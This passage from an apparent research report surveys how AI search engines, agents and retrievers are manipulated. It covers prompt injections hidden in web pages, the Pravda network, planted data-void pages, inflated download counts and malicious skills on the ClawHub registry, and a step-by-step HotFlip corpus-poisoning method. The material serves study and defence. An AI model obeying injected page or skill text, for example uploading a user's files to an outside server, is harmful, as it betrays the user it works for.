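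The trick works because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. This is sensible for a newspaper's latest article, which has no links or clicks yet, but the loan company's page gets the same head start. Renting would have defeated TrustRank as well. The AltaVista test gave each site a single score, so a page rented on one of the 178 seed sites would have had the seed's full trust without needing a link. The team had picked seed sites run by organisations that controlled their own content, but such an organisation can still let another company pay to publish there.

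Google began enforcing its site reputation abuse policy in May 2024, and in January 2025 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported a wave of manual actions against European sites. Some owners of penalised pages considered moving them. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving them to another established site could transfer the problem there, whereas moving them to a new domain with no reputation was much less likely to cause problems.

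The difficulty is that honest publishers also host other companies' material. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, describes sponsored sections and affiliate reviews as ordinary sources of income for news organisations. Google's reviewers consider whether the pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A coupon section that a newspaper curates with a partner would probably pass, while an anonymous article about cannabis oil, copied from an online marketplace and unrelated to the rest of a business magazine, would probably fail.

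After publishers complained, the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google replied that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim, but it gave way in part. Manual actions of this kind stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026, under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). A Commission spokesman quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers".

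In Europe, Google may now treat the rented section as separate from its host, so casino pages compete with other casino pages on their merits. In principle this is the more precise remedy, because it removes the borrowed reputation without adding a penalty. But it is also slower. Google says a separated section does not lose the host's ranking signals immediately, and a few weeks of high rankings may be enough for a payday lender to make a profit.

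Renting also suits people who want to influence AI-written answers. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one such network, notes that an article only has to be among the pages an AI search engine retrieves, so its promoters can publish on platforms the engine already trusts instead of building their own sites and links.

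## Planted web pages and AI search answers

A web page has to pass two selections before it can affect an AI search engine's answer. In the usual arrangement, described in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024), a language model turns the user's question into a search query, an ordinary search engine returns its top results, and the model reads those pages, or extracts from them, before writing its answer. The search engine makes the first selection when it ranks pages, and the model makes the second when it relies on some of the retrieved pages and ignores others. These are the last two of the three gates for a pool entry, ranking in the top-k and getting the model to follow it. The first gate, entry into the collection, hardly exists here because anyone can publish a web page.

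The studies of AI search measure what an assistant asserts or recommends. None of them tests whether planted pages change what it refuses, so they are only indirect evidence about safety example pools.

The sources that an AI search summary cites can differ considerably from the top search results. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, which suggests that Google picks sources for the two separately. The cited domains were more credible than those on the results page, but the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in the summaries.

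*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search engines filter out old-fashioned search spam during retrieval, but that text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

### Fake cameras on Bing

Nestaas and colleagues tested the second selection by itself. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on a domain they owned, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. Some pages contained a prompt injection, which is text in a document that a model may obey as an instruction. A typical injection, written in tiny white letters on a white background, told the model to recommend only that product. This text targets the model rather than the search ranking, which was the target of hidden keywords in early web spam.

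One test used two comparable invented cameras. Without an attack, Copilot always recommended both. When one camera's page contained an injection, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because it recommended the other less often. Another test included an invented camera alongside real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the injection and 59.4% with it, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

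Removing hidden commands would not solve the problem, because greeting the model and praising the product sometimes worked without them. Injections also worked better when they echoed the user's request. When the match was close, the attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0–9% otherwise.

A page could also promote a different page. Nestaas and colleagues hid instructions on one site for Copilot to cite only a certain invented newspaper. This worked at most 25% of the time, and most often when the model read the page with the instructions last. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot did not mention that page, so a user could not have traced the recommendation to it. Gemma similarly complied most when the harmful examples came right before the request.

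The experiment's pages ranked too low to appear in a normal search, so the team bypassed this first selection by telling the search engines to look on its own domain. As a partial check, they put an injection on their laboratory's GitHub page, which did rank highly, and it affected answers to an ordinary question about the laboratory. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, treats the vulnerability as established but reports that the products have changed since. *SafeGEO*, a newer test suite by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), also starts after retrieval. Rewriting seller-controlled pages raised the rate at which flawed products entered an agent's recommendations by up to 83.2 percentage points.

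### When every seller manipulates

If one seller gains from an injection, its competitors have a reason to use one too. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many of their pages carried an injection. Let r(a, k) be how often the assistant recommends a seller's product, where *a* is 1 if that seller attacks and 0 if not, and *k* is the number of other sellers who attack. The results had this pattern:

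r(1, k) > r(0, k) for every k from 0 to 3, but r(1, 3) < r(0, 0)

Each seller gains by attacking, whatever the others do, but does worse when all four attack than when none does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend any product when it encountered several injections, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

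Two owners of link farms could both gain by linking their target pages. But when four sellers each instruct the model to recommend only their own product, some of the recommendations disappear, and the user loses as well.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale manipulation is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

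NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. Its report, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), says the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. By contrast, they found few false answers and attributed those to a shortage of good sources for obscure questions.

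| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, yes or no |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caution | Confirming it |
| Responses that repeated a claim | 33.6% of 450 | 5% of 416 |
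| Responses that linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8% |

In the last two rows, the studies disagree much more about false answers than about links to Pravda, probably in part because they worded their questions differently. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted that premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 responses linked to Pravda. NewsGuard also designed its malicious prompts to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, so they are a fair test of what a propagandist could extract but a poor guide to what an ordinary reader would see.

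Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and that it counted answers as misinformation even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The second complaint is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it called the claim misinformation. It did, however, count an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful.

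Neither study shows that Pravda's pages caused most of the false answers. NewsGuard's 33.6% rate of false answers represents 151 responses, but only 56 responses of any kind linked to the network, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never show sources, which accounts for some of the missing links. In the other study, 21 responses supported a false claim, and only four of those cited Pravda pages as support. Gemini, which never linked to Pravda, gave about 14 of the 21. Since the network copies its stories from Russian state media and other outlets, a chatbot can pick up the same claim elsewhere.

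### Data voids or grooming

This shortage of good sources is the data void that Google's warning banners were meant to flag. To see whether data voids explained the links to Pravda, Alyukov and colleagues compared three types of question. Three questions covered well-known claims that mainstream media had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five asked about obscure details, and another five came from NewsGuard. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025), an appendix to the study, describes the obscure details as available only in pro-Kremlin sources. The questions about well-known claims produced no links to Pravda, while those about obscure details produced 20 and NewsGuard's produced 14.

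This supports the void explanation, but obscurity alone was not enough. According to another appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), two of the five obscure questions produced no links. Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini supplied none. The differences between these search systems seem to matter at least as much as the gap in coverage.

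Most of the links came with a warning, though often a weak one. Of the 30 responses that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, ten described "conflicting reports", as if the network were one reputable source among several. Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had successfully flooded the models, its sites would turn up for all kinds of questions. This is a good argument against the idea that volume has changed what chatbots say in general, but a weaker one against manipulation, because the sites of an attacker who deliberately filled data voids (topics with few other sources) would also turn up for only some questions. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it unlikely because Pravda copies material indiscriminately and does not concentrate on obscure claims. But a network that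 copies millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it aims at them.

The two explanations therefore overlap, because the network supplies the Pravda articles and a lack of competing pages lets them rank highly. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has made the same connection in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. NewsGuard's word "infected" is stronger than its link counts can support, while the other study's subtitle, which attributes the links to "information gaps, not manipulation", goes too far in ruling manipulation out.

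### What would settle the dispute

A better experiment would put the same questions to the same chatbots under different conditions. With web search switched off, any remaining false claim would have to come from the model's training or be made up by the model. With search on but the Pravda sites blocked, a false claim could still come from another page. Publishing an accurate page about an obscure claim would be the most informative test. If the Pravda links then disappeared from the answers, the earlier lack of accurate pages was responsible, but if they stayed, the network's volume or ranking tricks would be a more likely cause. None of these tests would prove what the network's owners intend.

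A company can block a website from its search results at once, but it has to retrain a model to remove what the model learned from that site. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the number of archived English-language articles rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

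An archived page may also never reach a model. The lab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but could not get the large open model Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of their text. It could not run the same test on Pravda, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data. So there is good evidence that Pravda pages reach chatbots through search, but the concern that they also reach them through training is so far only plausible. NewsGuard warns that blocking the network is difficult because it keeps adding domains.

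### Planted pages in live search

Other researchers have since tested the void explanation directly by inventing topics and publishing pages about them. In the simplest test, a prank in early 2026, a BBC reporter spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, quotes his account. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. Despite the post's title, the change almost certainly came through live search, since retraining a model takes far longer.

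In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version. They created 56 data voids, for example by coining a term, reviving a disused one, or attaching an invented detail to a recent event. They published one page for each void, including one that explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone.

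The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and nearly all of those repeated its content and linked to it. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page. A sceptical tone helped slightly at most. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between assistants.

Whether search engines had indexed the page mattered far more. Guerra and colleagues put 41 pages either on an established domain or on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and these pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. They put the other 15 on new sites and left search engines to discover them. The rate across all 56 pages was 31%, which the 41 pages account for by themselves, so the other 15 must have appeared in almost no answers. The first selection is still an obstacle, but submitting a page to a search engine is an easy way past it.

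These results are for questions that used the attacker's own unusual terms or claims, on topics with no competing pages. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already persuaded the user to look up the topic. The one page tied to a heavily covered story appeared in 11.1% of answers, but a single page is weak evidence.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, compared topics with different amounts of competition. They posted articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a topic of existing debate on public platforms that AI search engines already liked to cite. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the team could tell when an answer had used it. They then queried ten AI search platforms for seven days. The percentages below count only responses from the day a platform first cited one of the articles:

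| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Responses citing an article | Responses using its distinctive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week, including the days before any citation, the platforms cited a planted article in 17.5% of responses and used its distinctive content in 7.5%. Nobody had written about the invented product either, but the questions used for it asked for comparisons and buying advice, so established products could presumably compete with it. A planted article about a new name can therefore still face competition if the user's question has other good answers.

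The difference between the invented concept and the existing debate is the best evidence so far for the void explanation, which should also apply to safety example pools. When a pool has few entries on a topic, a planted entry has a low score to beat, and the model sees less that contradicts it. Such topics would then be the easiest targets in a pool of refusals, though neither team tested such a pool.

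Where the attacker publishes also matters. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that one article on a favoured platform had more effect than over 20 similar posts on platforms that AI search seldom cited. A self-hosted blog with 40 posts was still uncited after a week. Of 22 favoured platforms that the team tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

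Some businesses already sell the service of planting web pages to influence AI search answers, under the name generative engine optimisation (GEO). For $14, a vendor published 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five platforms in 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search platform cited a post and repeated its planted details. One purchase cannot show how often such services succeed, but the price suggests that many attackers could afford to keep trying.

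### Google's rules on AI answers

On 15 May 2026, three months after reports of the hot-dog prank, Google clarified that its spam rules apply to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that the clarification extended existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones; the penalties are unchanged.

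The rules clearly forbid the hidden white text in the camera experiment, and the rule against scaled content abuse seems to cover much of the Pravda network. A single readable page with a false claim, such as the hot-dog page, is harder to classify. It presumably counts as an attempt to manipulate AI answers, but a reviewer would first have to recognise that the claim is false or the motive manipulative. Nestaas and colleagues point out a related difficulty. Search companies have long encouraged site owners to write pages that match what people search for, and a close match also makes a model more likely to favour a page.

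Google's rules also only partly cover posts on other people's platforms. The rule against exploiting an established site's reputation does not count forums, comment sections or press-release services as violations merely because they publish outside material. The rule on user-generated spam covers spammy posts there, but a post that looks like an ordinary product comparison may not be recognisable as spam. Google's wording also applies only to AI responses in Google Search and does not mention the Gemini app, which repeated the hot-dog ranking too.

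## Fake download counts in the ClawHub skill registry

The planted pages in those experiments could change an assistant's answers, but an agent skill can change an agent's actions, because the agent follows the skill's instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) describes a typical skill as a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for one kind of task. The folder can also contain scripts. An agent using the skill reads the instructions into its prompt and may run the scripts with its own privileges.

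OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that can manage a user's email, files and calendar. Its users get skills from a public registry, ClawHub. The security firm Koi counted 2,857 skills there in early February 2026, and *Skill-Composer* (2026) puts the number at over 85,000 in November. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill took only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The first gate, entry into the collection, was therefore almost as open as on the web.

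### How ClawHub ranked skills

OpenClaw's *API and trust*, part of the registry's documentation, lists three ingredients of a search score: the similarity between the embeddings of the query and the skill, a bonus for query words that appear in the skill's name, and a smaller bonus for downloads. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, model the score as

S = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads)

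With a natural logarithm, 579 downloads (the average in a sample of 3,000 skills) add 0.51 to the score and 20,000 add 0.79, so most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred downloads. A good name raises the score more. In *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, Zhang, who publishes video-editing skills, recorded scores above 3.0 for skills with the search term in their short name and at most about 2.0 for the rest.

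Downloads could matter far more on the website than this formula suggests. The skills page sorted by downloads by default and kept that order when a visitor searched, so the matching skill with the most downloads appeared first. An agent searching from the command line instead received results ranked by the formula. On 14 March 2026, ClawHub adopted a contributor's code change, *fix: default skills search to relevance* (Wangnov, 2026), which made relevance the default order for searches on the page.

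### O'Reilly's inflated skill

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, tested the download count by publishing a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which offered to turn any idea into a business plan and contained a harmless backdoor. He told The Stack that he had been able to raise its count to over 4,000 because the registry didn't limit requests or check for repeated downloads by the same person. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

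These are O'Reilly's own figures. Lier's *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor* gives a more specific figure, 16 developers in eight hours, but it deserves less weight because the article is an AI-assisted retelling of a Reddit post.

ClawHub's *Wed*, a listing for a copy of the skill, shows about 14,900 downloads but only two installs. Some gap is normal because, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the install count includes only logged-in users who have not switched reporting off, and counts each of them once. But a ratio of more than 7,000 to one is suspicious, and a registry could check for it automatically. ClawKit, another directory, labels the skill "Official Verified" on its *wed* page, directly above a description of how the skill demonstrates an attack and how easy download counts are to inflate.

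### Silverfort's test

By March, ClawHub had protected its normal download route with two checks, according to *Hijacking trust* by Silverfort, a company that sells identity security. The registry blocked any internet address or account that sent too many requests, and it counted only one download of a given skill per address or account per hour.

Neither check helped, because both ran before the function that adds to the counter, and anyone could call that function directly to add downloads without logging in or downloading anything. ClawHub's developers had evidently meant only their own software to use it.

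Silverfort published a skill that connected OpenClaw to Outlook for email and meetings. The skill also sent the user's name and the computer's domain name to a Silverfort server. The researchers then added more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days they recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. They reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub fixed it in under 24 hours.

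The number of executions doesn't measure how many people Silverfort reached. An agent may run an email skill many times a day, and 50 agents running it 13 times a day would produce 3,900 executions in six days. Silverfort also had no comparison skill with an honest download count, so it can't rule out that some of those users would have found the skill anyway. Still, a new skill with no downloads would have been hard to notice on a page sorted by downloads. If the six days ended before the disclosure, most of them fell before ClawHub corrected the sorting.

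Most of this account, including the executions, the cities and the companies, relies on Silverfort's own claims. Silverfort has a commercial interest, and the same post recommends its plugin for checking skills. The flaw itself is better supported, because ClawHub's code is public and Silverfort links to the fix by Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator. O'Reilly's experiment also makes the result easier to believe.

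Closing the hole did not make the count reliable. With one counted download per address per hour, someone could add 20,000 false downloads by using about 120 addresses for a week. That would be a nuisance for a prankster, but easy for a criminal who controls a network of infected computers. Clicks in web search have the same weakness.

### An agent that trusted the score

Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill to manage email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and chose the malicious skill, explaining that it had the highest score. Silverfort attributes the score to the false downloads.

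That is plausible but unproven, since the agent did this once and Silverfort reports no run without the false downloads. An agent's explanation of its own choice is also weak evidence of why it made that choice. In the formula above, 20,000 downloads give a skill a lead of only 0.28 over a competitor with the average number. That lead could decide between two skills with similar descriptions, but a competitor with a better-matching name would still win.

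A skill's description can mislead agents even without a fake download count. Saha and colleagues gave four models a choice between a real skill and a copy whose description had one extra sentence claiming, for example, that the skill was more capable, actively maintained or secure. The two skills did the same thing, but the models chose the copy 77.6% of the time on average. Hiding download counts from agents would therefore remove one misleading signal but leave them relying on text that the publisher writes.

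### How common malicious skills are

Koi audited every skill on ClawHub in early February. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, examined slightly fewer skills from the same registry. *MalSkills* (2026) and a survey by Yi Liu and colleagues, summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), were larger and covered several registries.

| Audit | Skills examined | Skills counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
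| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" | 1.9% |
| Yi Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Without those, the malicious share would be about 0.2%, close to the larger surveys' results. Other vendors also reported high figures from that period. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads, and *SKILLLITE* cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the registry.

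Counts of malicious skills also depend on how an audit treats copies. The ClawHub part of *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 703 malicious skills, but Yang and colleagues found only 193 after removing duplicates. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of threats in the skill ecosystem, confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. That figure could be too high because it counts a skill republished under another name or account as a new one, or too low because some flagged skills were not reviewed.

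Studies also disagree because their definitions differ. Yang and colleagues called a skill malicious only if its author intended to compromise the user. By that standard, they confirmed 95 of the 157 skills in Liu's survey and 148 of the 193 from *MalSkillBench* as malicious. The others were harmless, risky without bad intent, or too unclear to judge. Figures for "security issues" are broader still, because they can include vulnerabilities that careless programmers left in honest skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites one study that found critical issues in 13.4% of skills and another that found vulnerabilities in 26.1%.

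The share of malicious skills in the registry matters less to users than the share near the top of the rankings. OpenSourceMalware found that one account's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads in total and included some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. Tom's Hardware reported another malicious skill on ClawHub's front page. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the ClawHavoc attackers inflated downloads and ratings to place their skills above legitimate ones. If so, criminals were already using O'Reilly's trick, and the download count may overstate the number of victims.

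### Later changes to ranking and screening

ClawHub has since reduced the influence of downloads. On 22 March, it began giving priority to skills whose short name exactly matches the query, according to Zhang's *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for 18 May say that search returns only items that match the query, with trust and popularity as tie-breakers. The documentation now describes downloads as a small factor.

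One later change, however, seems to weaken the protection against fake counts. The install count is harder to fake than the download count because each install needs a separate logged-in account. But according to a later version of the documentation, OpenClaw treats a request to sort by installs as a request to sort by downloads.

Giving downloads less weight makes a skill's wording matter more. Zhang got twelve first-place rankings in five days by changing only names and descriptions. Ten of those rankings disappeared overnight after the March change, but republishing the skills restored them. Saha and colleagues added a short passage to existing skills and scored them with their copy of ClawHub's formula. With an average number of downloads, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. Against the newest skills on the registry, they won 94% of the time with no downloads, but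 only 40% an hour later.

In February ClawHub began checking skills with the malware service VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills still available between February and May. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reported in March that one of them, omnicogg, had more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks. It was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. It has since demoted VirusTotal to a background signal and added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent.

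The new scanners raise many alarms. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's audit reports and found that NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of skills. In their tests, the best registry scanner missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If those rates held on ClawHub and 0.27% of its 85,000 skills were malicious, that scanner would catch about 220 of them and raise about 15,000 false alarms. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them and might go back to trusting the download count.

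### Ranking and running untrusted code

Silverfort's test exposed a ranking problem and a separate problem with running strangers' code. False downloads put the skill at the top, but any installed skill could have sent data from a user's computer, even one with an accurate download count. Repairing the counter left that risk in place. Restricting what skills may do would reduce the damage, but a useless or biased skill could still reach first place.

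One of Unit 42's five cases, money-radar, shows that the second problem depends little on ranking. The skill gave advice on banks and brokerages, and fetched its list of products from the publisher's server each time it ran. The publisher earned commissions on the recommendations and could change the list at any time, so even a reviewer who read every line of the skill could not have known what it would recommend the following week.

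Entries in a safety example pool contain no scripts, so the 3,900 executions do not indicate how much damage a planted example could do. The ranking problem applies directly to any pool that favours entries with more votes or recorded uses.

Skill registries are most like example pools when a skill consists only of text. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside server for "validation". The skill needs no script, and as with a planted demonstration, the harm depends on whether the model follows what it reads.

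## Adversarial passages that retrievers rank first

On ClawHub, a better-matching name could outrank 20,000 false downloads. A retriever that ranks only by embeddings ignores downloads entirely, so an attacker can raise a passage's rank through wording alone. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find text that would rank highly for many different questions. One 50-token passage reached the top 20 results for about 2,900 of 3,452 test questions.

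### One passage for many questions

The retrievers in that study gave a passage *p* and a query *q* the score E_q(q) · E_p(p), the dot product of their embeddings. E_q and E_p are the encoders for queries and passages. The attacker has a copy of the retriever and a sample *Q* of typical queries, but doesn't know what users will ask later. The aim is to find the passage *a* with the highest average score:

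a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) · Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′), summed over every *q* in *Q*

Nobody can try every possible passage, so Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, an older method that improves a text one token at a time:

1. Start with a random passage from the collection.
2. Pick one of its tokens at random and compute the gradient, which shows how the average score would change if the numbers that represent this token shifted slightly.
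3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement token at once, and shortlist the best 100.
4. Compute the real score for each of the 100 and keep the best one if it is an improvement.
5. Repeat up to 5,000 times.

The gradient makes the attack practical because one quick calculation replaces tens of thousands of separate trials. The finished passages are gibberish. One that targeted basketball questions contained "bulls" and "baskets" among dozens of unrelated words.

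A single passage cannot be close to questions about basketball, plant diseases and guitarists at once. Zhong and colleagues therefore used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group sample queries with similar embeddings, and generated one passage for each group.

An attack succeeded on a question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The easiest target was Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. Retrievers trained on such pairs, such as DPR and ANCE, were much harder to attack with one passage. But with 500 planted passages, the attack succeeded on at least 50% of test questions for all five retrievers in the main experiment. The collection, Natural Questions (NQ), has 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, so 500 is less than 0.02% of it.

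Counting any passage in the top 20 as a success is a generous standard, because a passage ranked 15th would never reach a model that is given only the top four entries.

The passages also worked on other subjects. Fifty passages generated from NQ questions succeeded against Contriever on 94.1% of questions about finance. On other retrievers, the success rate was below 0.5%, even between closely related models. The attack failed completely against BM25, a standard formula that matches words instead of embeddings.

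### The advantage of a long embedding

Much of Contriever's weakness comes from scoring passages by dot product, which equals |E_q(q)| · |E_p(p)| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the query embedding E_q(q) and the passage embedding E_p(p). A passage can score well if its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the query's or if its embedding is very long, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on length.

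In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) measured the lengths of passage embeddings. In one collection, Contriever's embeddings had an average length of 1.69 for ordinary passages and 8.51 for planted ones. If the query's embedding has length 1, a passage's score is the length of its embedding times its cosine with the query. An ordinary passage that closely matches the query, with a cosine of 0.9, then scores 1.52. A planted passage gets the same score with a cosine of only 0.18, even though it has little to do with the question. Under Dragon+, a newer retriever, planted passages' embeddings were only 8% longer than ordinary ones, so a planted passage would need a cosine of 0.83 to match the ordinary passage's score.

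Length thus raises a passage's score on every query, as PageRank does, but whoever writes the passage can control the length without links from anyone else.

The obvious remedy is to cap the length of passages' embedding vectors. When Zhong and colleagues did this for Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and the retriever's accuracy on the unpoisoned collection fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. They reasoned that the attack depends on long vectors because an attacker can't make a passage's vector point in the same direction as those of a wide range of queries.

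That reasoning does not hold for an attack on a single query. An attacker who knows the request can write one passage whose embedding points in almost the same direction as the request's. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that narrower attacks may be harder to detect this way. A narrow attack is the natural choice against a safety example pool, because the same person can write both the planted entry and the request.

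### What held up in 2025

Li and colleagues also reran the original code. These are the success rates on NQ with 50 planted passages, in percent:

| Retriever | 2023 result | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on labelled pairs | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 |

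The general pattern held up, but the fine-tuned Contriever was much more vulnerable than the first paper had reported. With a single passage, the attack succeeded on 48.4% of questions instead of 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original. They did not rerun the test with 500 passages, so only the 2023 paper supports the best-known result, a success rate of at least 50% on every retriever. The lower figure for DPR is a reason for some caution about that result.

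Comparing a passage with the average embedding of a batch of queries, instead of with each query in turn, cut the time to generate an adversarial passage from four hours to 15 minutes. This loses little, because the average of a passage's dot products with several queries equals its dot product with their average embedding.

The attack's failure to transfer between retrievers was also confirmed. Passages made for one retriever nearly always had a 0.0% success rate on another. Keeping the retriever secret therefore gives a defender real protection from this method, although many systems use public retrievers that an attacker could guess.

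Real attackers may not have a sample of user queries. Li and colleagues instead clustered passages from the collection and planted text equal to 0.01% of it, or roughly one passage among 8,674 and six among 57,638 on two small collections. Both versions of Contriever returned a planted passage in the top 20 for over 80% of questions, but the attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, built an attack that doesn't require knowing any queries in advance. It takes a document that already ranks well and produces a text with nearly the same embedding but different words. One model learns to turn embeddings back into text. A second, much smaller model shifts the document's embeddings as little as possible while changing as many of the resulting words as it can. The attacker still needs a copy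 of the retriever's encoder.

Li and Lupart describe the new attack as about as effective as HotFlip and four times as fast. It is clearly faster, at around two minutes per document, but which attack is more effective depends on the measure. Their main measure counts a success whenever the planted text outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, and the new attack did better on it in four of six datasets. HotFlip got more of its texts into the top ten on all six, including 77.3% on NQ compared with 49.0% for the new attack. A safety pool returns only a few entries, so HotFlip looks like the greater threat there unless a filter removes its gibberish.

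### Passages that also change the answer

Gibberish in the top results wastes a searcher's time but gives a language model nothing to repeat. Zhong and colleagues put a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised the rest. In a test of retrieval alone, ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten passages without a slogan.

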